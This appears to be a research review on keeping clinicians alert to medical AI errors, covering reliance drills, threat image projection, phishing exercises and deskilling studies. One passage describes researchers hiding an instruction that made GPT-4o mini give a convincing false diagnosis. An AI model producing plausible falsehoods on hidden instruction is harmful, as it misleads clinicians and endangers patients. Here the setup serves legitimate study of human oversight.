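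Practice cases should therefore include plenty of correct suggestions. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to advice, proposed a calibration phase before clinicians start using a system. Clinicians would work through a library of test cases chosen to show both the system's strengths and weaknesses. The paper leaves open how this would work in practice.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested a related kind of training outside medicine, teaching people when to rely on an AI system. On a driving-image task, people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time. People working with the AI scored 77.2% without the training and about 5 points higher after the training. On multiple-choice questions, where the AI was about 20 points better than people, the training made no difference.

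For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers also gave untrained participants recommendations on when to use the AI. This lowered accuracy by 5%, although the statistical evidence for the drop was weak, and added six seconds per question. The result suggests that telling people when to trust the AI, even case by case, does not replace training.

### How long the effect lasts

The longest Berlin sessions lasted two hours, with 20 correct diagnoses between failures. A clinician who receives 50 AI suggestions a day sees 20 in less than half a day and about 1,000 in a working month. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years in real work, and they did not retest the students later. In the study of people overseeing coding agents, extra checking after a failure appeared short-lived, so the protection could fade well before a yearly refresher.

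Hospitals already run refresher courses in resuscitation, which many clinicians rarely perform but may have to do without notice. They could also run refreshers on AI failures, but the same interval might not suit both. Resuscitation skills fade from lack of use, while clinicians lose the habit of checking AI suggestions as they see more correct ones. The right interval may therefore depend more on how many correct suggestions a clinician has seen since the last failure than on how much time has passed. A radiologist who reads with AI all day might need practice sooner than a family doctor who consults a chatbot once a week.

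Repetition seems to help with other emergencies. *Training for Pediatric Sepsis* describes a study by Dugan and colleagues in which paediatric residents who took part in more sepsis simulations diagnosed septic shock and gave fluids and antibiotics more accurately than those in only one. Even there, the best frequency remains unknown. According to *Novel Evaluation Metric and Quantified Performance of ChatGPT-4 Patient Management Simulations*, the Society for Simulation in Healthcare recommends short, frequent, spaced sessions that concentrate on a skill. This is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't establish whether practice on AI errors should happen every month or twice a year.

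Cost will also limit how often sessions can be repeated. Festor's experiment took about an hour per physician, so running it every three months would take each physician four hours a year and require a mannequin, a room and someone to play the nurse. Written cases are much cheaper, and language models can now produce realistic ones in large numbers, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* points out.

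A hospital could start with a short written session every three months and adjust the interval by testing clinicians on new errors just before each session. It could lengthen the gap if they still caught nearly as many errors as they had straight after the previous session, and shorten it if they caught far fewer. The tests would have to include both wrong suggestions and problems the AI fails to flag, since the ability to catch each can fade at a different rate. The results would probably still overstate clinicians' vigilance, because they expect errors in a training session more than they would in an unannounced drill on an ordinary shift.

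## How would a drill with planted AI errors run in a hospital, and would it work?

In a reliance drill, a hospital secretly plants an error in a few of its AI system's suggestions during ordinary work, checks whether the clinician catches it, and intervenes before the error can reach a patient. Nobody appears to have published a trial of one, but airports and large employers have run similar exercises for years. Their results suggest that a hospital could use a drill to measure what share of AI errors a department misses. It is much less certain that a drill would make clinicians miss fewer.

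### The procedure

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines a reliance drill as an exercise that deliberately makes a working AI system worse, to test whether people follow its advice on problems they would have solved better alone. A family doctor who accepts a planted error about a rare metabolic disease may not be over-reliant, because the doctor might have done no better without the AI. The drill's designers therefore need to know roughly what clinicians can do unaided, and to plant errors that those clinicians ought to recognise.

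The simplest way to plant an error is to edit the AI's output by hand. A hospital can also instruct a language model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, an exam question about a patient with an unusual heart sound, along with a hidden instruction to give a false answer and make it convincing. The model usually diagnosed a hole between the heart's upper chambers, the correct answer, when it didn't have the instruction, but with it the model diagnosed a narrowed aortic valve and added a plausible reason.

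Their medical example is a system that drafts replies to patients' emails, which a doctor can edit or send unchanged. The drill has five steps:

1. Decide what kind of error to plant. Doctors usually give patients accurate information, so any mistake that could harm the patient's health makes the draft worse than a doctor's own reply. The planted error should be small but important.
2. Assess the risk. Most patient emails are not urgent, and the hospital can set up the email system so that doctors cannot send anything during the drill.
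3. Run the drill. In about one email in a thousand, the model inserts a little inaccurate medical information. The hospital flags a doctor who tries to send it as possibly over-reliant.
4. Check for harm afterwards. The hospital makes sure that no error got through and debriefs the doctors, partly to stop them concluding that the AI is useless.
5. Respond to failures. Doctors learn of their mistake immediately. If many of them fail, the hospital can run a course, add safeguards or, in an extreme case, withdraw the AI.

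A doctor who answers 20 emails a day, 220 days a year, answers 4,400 a year and so would meet 4.4 planted errors, or one every ten working weeks. If dealing with each error took two minutes, the doctor would spend about nine minutes a year on the drills, compared with four hours for quarterly sessions in a simulator like Festor's. The hospital would be responsible for most of the work, which is writing the errors, checking that they are suitable and maintaining the software. Hunter and colleagues expect large organisations to do this themselves and smaller ones to hire specialists.

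Email suits a drill unusually well because the doctor has to press send before the reply can affect the patient. The drill should block the reply only after the doctor presses send, since a greyed-out button would reveal the test. Many other AI suggestions can affect a patient without the doctor pressing anything. For example, a doctor who sees a falsely low sepsis score may move on to the next bed without acting, which leaves the hospital no action to block.

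Scoring is also hard, because the software can check whether the planted error is still in the final text but not whether the doctor noticed it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real-world pilots, clinicians used AI drafts infrequently and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. The drafts also tended to be longer than the replies clinicians write themselves, so a doctor might delete a wrong sentence just to shorten the message. Low use also means that many doctors would see fewer than 4.4 planted errors a year.

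Hunter and colleagues propose a trial but report no results. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two unscored questions with a planted AI error, followed by feedback. The researchers would identify questions that the unaided students answered better than the students with AI advice, and check whether the drill narrowed that gap. They would also compare overall scores, in case the drill made students reject good advice.

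An optional fourth group would see the planted errors without feedback. This would separate the effect of seeing an error from the effect of being told about it, which the Berlin training experiments could not do. But an hour of exam questions would not show whether a drill every ten weeks keeps working doctors alert.

The idea has since spread without being tested. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors, called canaries, in the output of AI agents to check whether the people supervising the agents catch them. A supervisor who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The paper reports no trial either.

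### How many errors doctors send now

A 2025 study in *Digital Medicine* comes close to showing how doctors would do in the email drill. According to Medical Economics, a trade publication, primary care doctors answered fictitious patient messages using AI-drafted replies, some of which contained errors. Most doctors missed critical mistakes, including some with serious safety implications, and all but one sent at least one reply with an error.

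That last result sounds worse than the catch rate behind it, because a doctor who catches most errors can still miss one. Suppose each doctor sees four planted errors and has a 70% chance of catching each one. About three-quarters of the doctors will still send at least one error. If the chance is 50%, 94% will. The share of doctors who miss at least one error depends heavily on how many each doctor sees, so a hospital should instead report the share of planted errors caught.

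The exercise was also a simulation, without the waiting patients and competing work of a clinic. A drill would measure the same thing during real work and with the hospital's own AI system. It could also cover omissions, whereas Hunter and colleagues describe only adding wrong information. For example, a drill could remove from a draft the advice to seek urgent care if a symptom gets worse.

### The hazards and the proposed remedies

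The most serious hazard is that a planted error harms a patient. In a department of 50 doctors, planting one error per thousand emails would mean about 220 planted errors a year. If the doctors missed 30% of them, they would try to send about 66 harmful replies. Only the software's block would stop those replies, so the software would have to be more dependable than the doctors it is testing.

The block also doesn't cover every way a draft can affect care. A doctor might read a wrong dose in a draft, decide to phone the patient instead, and repeat the dose on the phone. A safer system would reveal the planted error and show the original version as soon as the doctor closed the draft, even if the doctor hadn't tried to send it.

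Hunter and colleagues advise more caution with live drills where decisions are urgent, irreversible or hard to predict, and where few other safeguards exist. In the most dangerous settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Hospitals could apply the same rule to AI systems that recommend drug doses in intensive care, though the results would be less realistic.

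A drill could also cause delays in an emergency. Even a false alarm about a draft takes time to resolve, and some patient emails turn out to be urgent. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager could secretly schedule drills away from emergencies, or that doctors could suspend them when necessary. The option to suspend seems essential, but doctors might keep drills suspended during busy periods, when a hospital would most like to know how well they check. Recording how long drills are suspended would at least show how much of the working day the results leave out.

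Staff may resent the deception. Hunter and colleagues warn that people could become anxious if they might be tricked at any moment, and recommend monitoring morale and mental health. They also worry that some users would avoid the drills by turning to unmonitored AI systems on the internet. A doctor who did this might paste patients' details into a public chatbot, so the drills could create a new privacy risk.

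Simulated phishing, in which employers send their own staff fake scam emails, gives some idea of how people react. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier interviews in which employees generally liked the exercises and saw them as a chance to test themselves. The interviews were voluntary, so those who took part may have been more favourable than their colleagues. Other studies it cites found stress, fatigue from too many warnings and a loss of confidence.

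How well the drills work probably depends heavily on how the hospital uses the results. At UC San Diego Health, where Ho and colleagues ran their study, employees knew about the exercises but not their timing, and managers assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. Hospitals could run reliance drills the same way. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could later use the data to evaluate staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to improve their score on it. Doctors who expected a penalty might learn to recognise the drills without getting better at catching real AI errors.

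Doctors might also over-correct and start rejecting good suggestions. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI system that drew diagrams. The more errors the 577 participants saw, the less they used the system. But those error rates were 10%, 30% and 50%, at least a hundred times the rate in the email drill. A drill adds so few errors that they should hardly change a doctor's view of how often the system is wrong. If doctors do over-correct, the more likely reason is that a near miss with a patient's treatment is hard to forget.

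Hunter and colleagues would deal with this in the debriefing by telling doctors that the AI makes mistakes but also notices things they might overlook. The hospital would still need to check that the message worked. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. For the email drill, independent reviewers could sample ordinary drafts that doctors had rejected or rewritten and judge how many were already correct. If that number rose after a drill, the doctors might be losing time and sometimes accuracy.

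### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airport security screeners search X-ray images for weapons, which are easier to miss because they almost never appear. Most airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that airports do this with about 1% to 4% of bags.

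A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was fictional. If it was, the picture reappears without the projected item, and the screener must check it again for a real threat. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag. The projections make targets more common and give screeners regular feedback, which they would rarely get from real bombs. They also produce a score for each screener, and European Union rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold.

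It is hard to say how much threat image projection improves detection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The share that screeners caught rose during that time. Experience, training or the selection of better staff may have improved detection, but screeners may also have recognised images they had seen before. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so screeners could still see many of them repeatedly. There was also no group working without projections, so we can't tell how much of the rise the projections caused.

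Screeners with higher projection scores also tended to do better at catching real objects. The airport ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security, and screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%. Screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real objects, so their scores were more useful for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they would catch.

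A hospital might expect the same from planted AI errors. The share of planted errors that staff catch would probably show which departments check more carefully, but it would match the share of real errors they catch only if the planted errors were as hard to notice as the real ones. Airports have found this difficult to arrange.

Some projections look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of images and found visible flaws in 24%. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, while in others it lay at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings. The share rose to 34% when they included images in which the whole scenario was implausible. The problem was worst for loose items in a tray, where 65% of images had a flaw or an implausible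 scenario, compared with 8% for bags.

*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested whether this mattered by showing 83 screeners 600 such images, with and without the projected weapon. Weapons that passed through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to notice the weapon before seeing that its position is impossible. Weapons at an odd angle were easier to find, and screeners would have missed an estimated 6.5 percentage points more of them without the flaw. Because only about one image in six had this flaw, removing it would have raised the overall miss rate by about one point, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

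The choice of bags mattered more. Leaving out images of bags with few contents lowered the detection rate by about 10 points. The software often picks an easy bag instead of the cluttered one a smuggler would probably choose. A hospital would make the equivalent mistake if it planted errors in short, simple replies and then concluded that doctors also catch errors in long, complicated ones.

Planted text can have visible flaws too. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a hidden instruction to write a very short explanation. If ordinary drafts are long, doctors could learn that a short one is probably a test. It would be safer to let the AI write its normal draft and then change a single fact, such as a dose or the number of days before a follow-up visit. The style, length and layout would stay the same, so the doctor could catch the error only by noticing that the fact was wrong.

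Airports can also avoid flaws by inserting a complete, prepared image of a bag with a weapon in it. Staff can inspect these images beforehand and remove the unrealistic ones. They can also insert prepared images without weapons, to measure false alarms. This works only if the screener cannot see that the real bag on the belt is different. Similarly, a radiologist who reads scans remotely does not see the patient, so a hospital could add an invented patient to the reading list, with an old scan and a wrong AI finding. No real patient would depend on the result. The method would not suit a family doctor who recognises most of the names in the inbox.

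The biggest difference between airport screening and the email drill is frequency. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bags carried a projection, 29 times the proposed rate for emails. Each screener saw an average of 345 projections in six months. If one AI draft in a hundred contains a serious error, planting an error in one more draft per thousand raises the total only from 1% to 1.1%, which is too little to make errors feel common.

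Keeping people alert through the frequency of errors alone takes a much higher error rate than one in a thousand. Harvard's D3 institute describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice on job applications and told them how accurate it was. Recruiters whose AI was about 75% accurate outperformed those whose AI was about 85% accurate, because they were less inclined to accept its choice automatically. To lower an AI system's accuracy by that much, a hospital would have to plant errors in one suggestion in ten. A drill at one in a thousand would instead have to work by surprising doctors and showing them what they missed.

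*Looks Fine to Me* offers some support for this, as its participants said that an AI failure could "snap" them back into checking. Many failures go unnoticed, but in a drill, the doctor learns of a missed error within seconds. Phishing exercises work on the same principle, and researchers have tested them on far more people.

### Fake scam emails at UC San Diego Health

In 2023, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, including doctors and nurses, about once a month for eight months. It randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, people who clicked a link in a fake email saw a training page. Some of these pages were interactive, and some discussed the email the person had just fallen for. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw an ordinary error page and did not learn that the email was a test.

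The groups with training clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the emails. By another measure, they were 9.5% less likely to fall for one. This is probably the best available estimate of what a hospital gains by telling staff about their failures in a planted test. It slightly understates the effect on people who received training, because the average includes those who had never clicked and so received none. But the average effect of a reliance drill would be diluted in the same way if only those who failed got feedback. At a catch rate of 70%, a doctor who met 4.4 planted errors a year would miss about 1.3 of them and get feedback roughly every nine months.

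Few people paid much attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than those who opened one but did not finish it. This could be because more careful people tend to finish training, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains all of the difference, since people who completed a non-interactive page showed no such advantage. Each additional non-interactive session a person completed was associated with an 18.5% increase in the odds of a later failure, though only people who kept clicking could complete several.

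The wording of the fake email made far more difference than the training. A message about their Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about a change in vacation policy got 30.8%. A hospital that planted easy errors in spring and hard ones in autumn could therefore wrongly conclude that its doctors had stopped checking. To avoid this, it should draw errors at random from the same pool throughout the year and have experienced clinicians try them first to gauge their difficulty.

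Passing one test was also a poor predictor of passing the next. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails and then fell for the eighth. A hospital that retrained only the doctors who failed would leave out many who would fail later. It could instead follow airports and give feedback after each planted error to everyone, including those who caught it.

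Earlier trials were no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 employees at another organisation, in which people trained after clicking did worse than those who were not. In a later, smaller study by Lain's group, training helped a little, but no more than an email warning of consequences for future failures. An experiment by Caputo and colleagues found no significant effect. Most favourable results come from laboratories, where volunteers may spend 15 minutes on material that an employee at work closes immediately.

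If most of the benefit comes from a simple reminder, reliance drills look mildly promising, because finding out that one nearly sent a patient the wrong dose is a strong reminder. Doctors may also take a planted clinical error more seriously than a fake notice about vacation days, since giving patients correct advice is central to their job, while phishing is a side issue for most hospital staff. But the phishing exercises were monthly, and the email drill would reach each doctor less than half as often.

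### Why the drill can score a department but not a doctor

Buser and colleagues also worked out how many projected threats each screener needs to see for an airport to compare screeners fairly. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from luck and the difficulty of the images each person got. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, took about 100 projected threats per screener. It took more in later years, when most screeners scored so highly that they were hard to tell apart.

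At 4.4 planted errors a year, a doctor would need about 23 years to reach 100. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the airport data well, gives the reliability of a shorter test. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A year of drills would include about 4.4 planted errors, or 0.044 times as many as a 100-error test. If the 100-error test has a reliability of *r* = 0.7, a year of drills has a reliability of 0.09, so about nine-tenths of the variation between doctors' scores would be due to chance. This assumes that doctors differ about as much as screeners do. Nobody has measured that, but the assumption would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

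Individual scores would be misleading. Suppose one doctor catches 90% of planted errors in the long run and another catches 70%, and each meets four a year. The better doctor will miss at least one in about a third of years, while the weaker doctor will catch all four in about a quarter of years. A manager who looked at one year's results would often praise or retrain the wrong person.

A drill can measure a group's catch rate more precisely than one doctor's, because the members' results can be added together. In the table, doctors are assumed to catch 70% of planted errors on average. The standard error is the typical difference, due to chance, between the measured rate and the true one.

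| Group | Planted errors a year | Standard error | Change between two years that would stand out from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doctor | 4.4 | 22 points | 61 points |
| 10 doctors | 44 | 7 points | 19 points |
| 50 doctors | 220 | 3 points | 9 points |

A department of 50 could therefore say with some confidence that it catches between 64% and 76% of planted errors, but not whether a fall from 70% to 65% the following year was real. A practice with ten doctors would learn little from a single year, but it could pool its results with similar practices that use the same AI system.

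This creates a problem for the last step of the procedure. Hunter and colleagues suggest a warning for a doctor who fails a drill and a compulsory course for one who keeps failing. The warning is reasonable because it concerns an error the doctor actually made. The course requires a judgement about the person, and for such decisions Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. Reaching that level took 159 to 324 projections per screener, which would mean 36 to 74 years of planted emails. A hospital that wants to retrain people on the basis of drills should retrain the whole department. It has little reason to keep individual scores, and discarding them would also remove much of the cause for resentment.

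A drill could measure individual doctors if it planted errors more often. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a doctor would see about 128 planted errors a year, or more than one every two working days, and reach 100 in a little over nine months. But each one takes time, could get past the block and gives the doctor another reason to distrust the system. A hospital could instead test doctors outside live work. Testing a doctor on 100 written cases with planted errors would take a few hours and put no patient at risk, although doctors would know they were being tested.

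The same arithmetic gives the size of trial needed to test whether drills improve checking. Doctors in one group would get immediate feedback on each planted error. In the other group, the system would block the email with an ordinary technical message, like the error page in San Diego, and restore the correct draft. At one planted error per thousand emails, the trial would need about 600 doctors for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 75%. It would need about 5,500 to detect a gain of 1.7 points, as in the phishing study. Planting one error per hundred emails would cut these numbers to about 110 and 1,000, and each doctor would then see one planted error a week.

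## Does regular work without the AI keep clinicians able to question it?

Regular work without the AI might keep clinicians able to question it, but nobody has compared clinicians who do this with clinicians who don't. The argument for it is that clinicians can reject a wrong AI suggestion only by judging the case independently, and people lose skills they stop using. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

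However, clinicians may keep a skill and still not use it. Chen's mammography readers had found cancers on their own, so they knew what a tumour looked like, but they missed the same cancers six weeks later when they used the detection tool. Unaided practice would have to preserve clinicians' skills and get clinicians to use them while the AI is on. Most of the evidence concerns only whether the skills survive.

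### A fall in unaided detection in Poland

In colonoscopy, AI marks possible polyps on the live video. A common measure of how well doctors search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced AI and the three months after. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the researchers could see how the same 19 doctors did without it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

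Before the doctors had the AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 colonoscopies (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

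The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched faster. The study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, an omission that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important.

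Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the AI should have kept the rate at 28.4% or higher. Either the AI also weakened their search while it was on, or something else had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it.

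Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, by 8.4 and 12.1 points, compared with about 1 and 4 points at the other two. The researchers acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back on their own.

Three months is a short time to forget a skill these doctors had practised for an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, the problem was effort rather than skill, and more unaided days might not fix it. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, probably far more than any hospital would require. If the AI caused the fall, this much unaided work did not prevent it, though the fall might have been larger without that work. If something else caused it, the study gives hospitals no reason to schedule unaided work.

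### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Sánchez looked for direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and found only the Polish study. Two studies have since looked for the same effect in colonoscopy and not found it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

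| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first.

The trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The 5-millimetre threshold also excludes the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing.

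Timing could also explain the difference. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If they are right, doctors may recover after months without the AI, but working without it one day a week may not be enough.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, performed by 53 doctors according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Adenoma detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but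 notes that the study included no beginners and that its research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Japanese result fits the idea that regular unaided work protects doctors, because the hospital did about half of the colonoscopies in the analysis without AI. But the Polish centres had a similar split, and their rate fell. To find out whether unaided work helps, researchers would have to assign some doctors to use AI all the time and others to work without it for, say, a tenth of their cases.

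### Students who learned with the AI

Trainees who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that experienced clinicians risk losing. 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026) summarises a Guardian article by Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon. They argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason can relearn it, but one who never learned may not be able to. They propose that trainees regularly handle cases without AI.

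*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital that complicate this argument. Medical students with no radiology experience were taught to judge whether lung nodules on CT scans were cancerous. In the first experiment, 336 students attended a lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, with or without AI output. They then judged 30 scans, half of which showed cancer, again with or without the AI. The AI was right on 25 of the 30.

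| AI in the workshop | AI in the test | Accuracy | Share of cancers caught, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | – |
| No | Yes | 75% | 9 points lower |
| Yes | No | 71% | 5 points lower |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 5 points higher |

Students who had AI in only one phase became more accurate mainly by raising fewer false alarms, but they missed more cancers. The two 5-point differences are statistically weak. The 9-point fall is not, and a hospital that looked only at accuracy would not have noticed it.

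Learning with the AI made little difference to how often students followed its mistakes. On the five scans that the AI got wrong, students followed it 35% of the time if they had trained with it and 33% if they had not. But students who had trained with it rejected its correct suggestions less often (16% compared with 23%).

The second experiment, with 240 new students, tested whether the benefit lasted after the AI was removed. On the last 15 scans, which everyone judged without AI, students who had never had it scored 78%. Those who had seen its predictions in the workshop scored 82%, and those who had used it on the first 15 test scans scored 88%. Practising with the AI taught students more than practising without it. The AI marked the nodule and estimated the chance of cancer, which gave students a fairly reliable answer to learn from, while those working without it apparently got no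 corrections. Unaided cases may teach clinicians little unless someone tells them afterwards what they missed.

The students who had practised with AI also made fewer of the same mistakes as one another. The researchers simulated groups of three students deciding by majority on scans read without AI. Groups of students who had practised with AI were right 93% of the time, compared with 82% for groups who had never had it. When readers make different mistakes, a colleague giving a second opinion is more likely to catch what the first reader missed.

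These results come from complete beginners and only 30 scans, and they can't show what happens after a year of daily AI use. The type of AI may matter too. Lenharo describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code. He et al. point out that their students could not simply copy an answer, because they had to combine the AI's estimate with what they saw on the scan. A chatbot that writes out a complete diagnosis lets a student skip that step.

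### Proposals borrowed from aviation

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Several proposals come from aviation, where researchers have linked heavy use of automation to weaker manual flying. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a paper by eye doctors and flight-safety staff from Lufthansa, recommend three forms of work without AI:

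- Practising clinicians would do a minimum amount of unaided work. The paper doesn't say how much.
- Hospitals would use cases read without AI as a benchmark and track how each clinician's results change. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme already tests its human graders regularly.
- Where AI has become routine, hospitals would sometimes switch it off without warning. These "surprise breaks" would show whether staff can work safely without it.

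A surprise break can show whether a ward could cope with a computer failure. Unlike a reliance drill with planted errors, it can't show whether staff would notice a wrong suggestion, because they can see that the AI is off and know to take more care.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also recommend scheduled periods without AI, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They regard some loss of unaided skill as acceptable. Doctors who spend less effort spotting polyps may spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. In the Polish study, however, detection with AI was lower than unaided detection had been before AI was introduced, so the figures show no sign of such a gain.

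The aviation rules are looser than the comparison may suggest. Ong and colleagues report that airlines encourage pilots to fly manually on routine flights when conditions allow, such as in good weather or when there is little else to do. Pilots must, however, train in simulators, for 48 hours every three years in the European Union. Even so, in 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed in San Francisco after failing to notice that the automatic throttle was not maintaining their speed.

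Clinicians resemble pilots in that both supervise reliable systems and must step in when those systems fail, which happens too rarely to keep either in practice. But clinicians get less feedback on their mistakes. A pilot who drifts off course while flying by hand can see it on the instruments and correct it, whereas a doctor who misses a polyp usually gets no sign of the error, and the patient may develop cancer years later.

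Pilots also know better than clinicians when to take over. Ong and colleagues note that automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use them. Language models have no comparable limits. Manual flying prepares a pilot to take over from the automation, but a clinician often has to disagree with an AI system that appears to be working normally.

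### Handing the task back for ten minutes

*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a period of manual work helps people supervise automation once it is back on. Participants operated a flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked after the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed.

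Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine task from the automation for ten minutes, then handed it back. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Comparison groups left the task automated throughout. All groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes, but both groups with a manual period caught significantly more afterwards.

This is better evidence for unaided practice than the colonoscopy studies, because it measured whether people caught the automation's failures rather than how well they performed without it. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the manual period probably renewed people's attention to the engine gauges. That would favour brief, frequent breaks over an occasional AI-free week. For example, a radiologist reading 60 scans with AI could read six in the middle without it.

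The improvement may not carry over to medicine. The experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, and noticing a failed engine system is simpler than noticing a wrong diagnosis. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI for months, but the study did not measure how many of the AI's misses they caught, so it neither supports nor contradicts the simulator result.

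### What patients lose when the AI is off

A patient treated without AI may get worse care. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the disease, cites an analysis of 28 trials in which AI reduced the adenoma miss rate by 55%.

The difference seems smaller in ordinary practice. In 17,604 routine colonoscopies, *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* found adenoma detection rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without, and no significant difference for advanced adenomas. At Zhou's hospital, a three-month trial found no benefit, and the unit stopped using the system.

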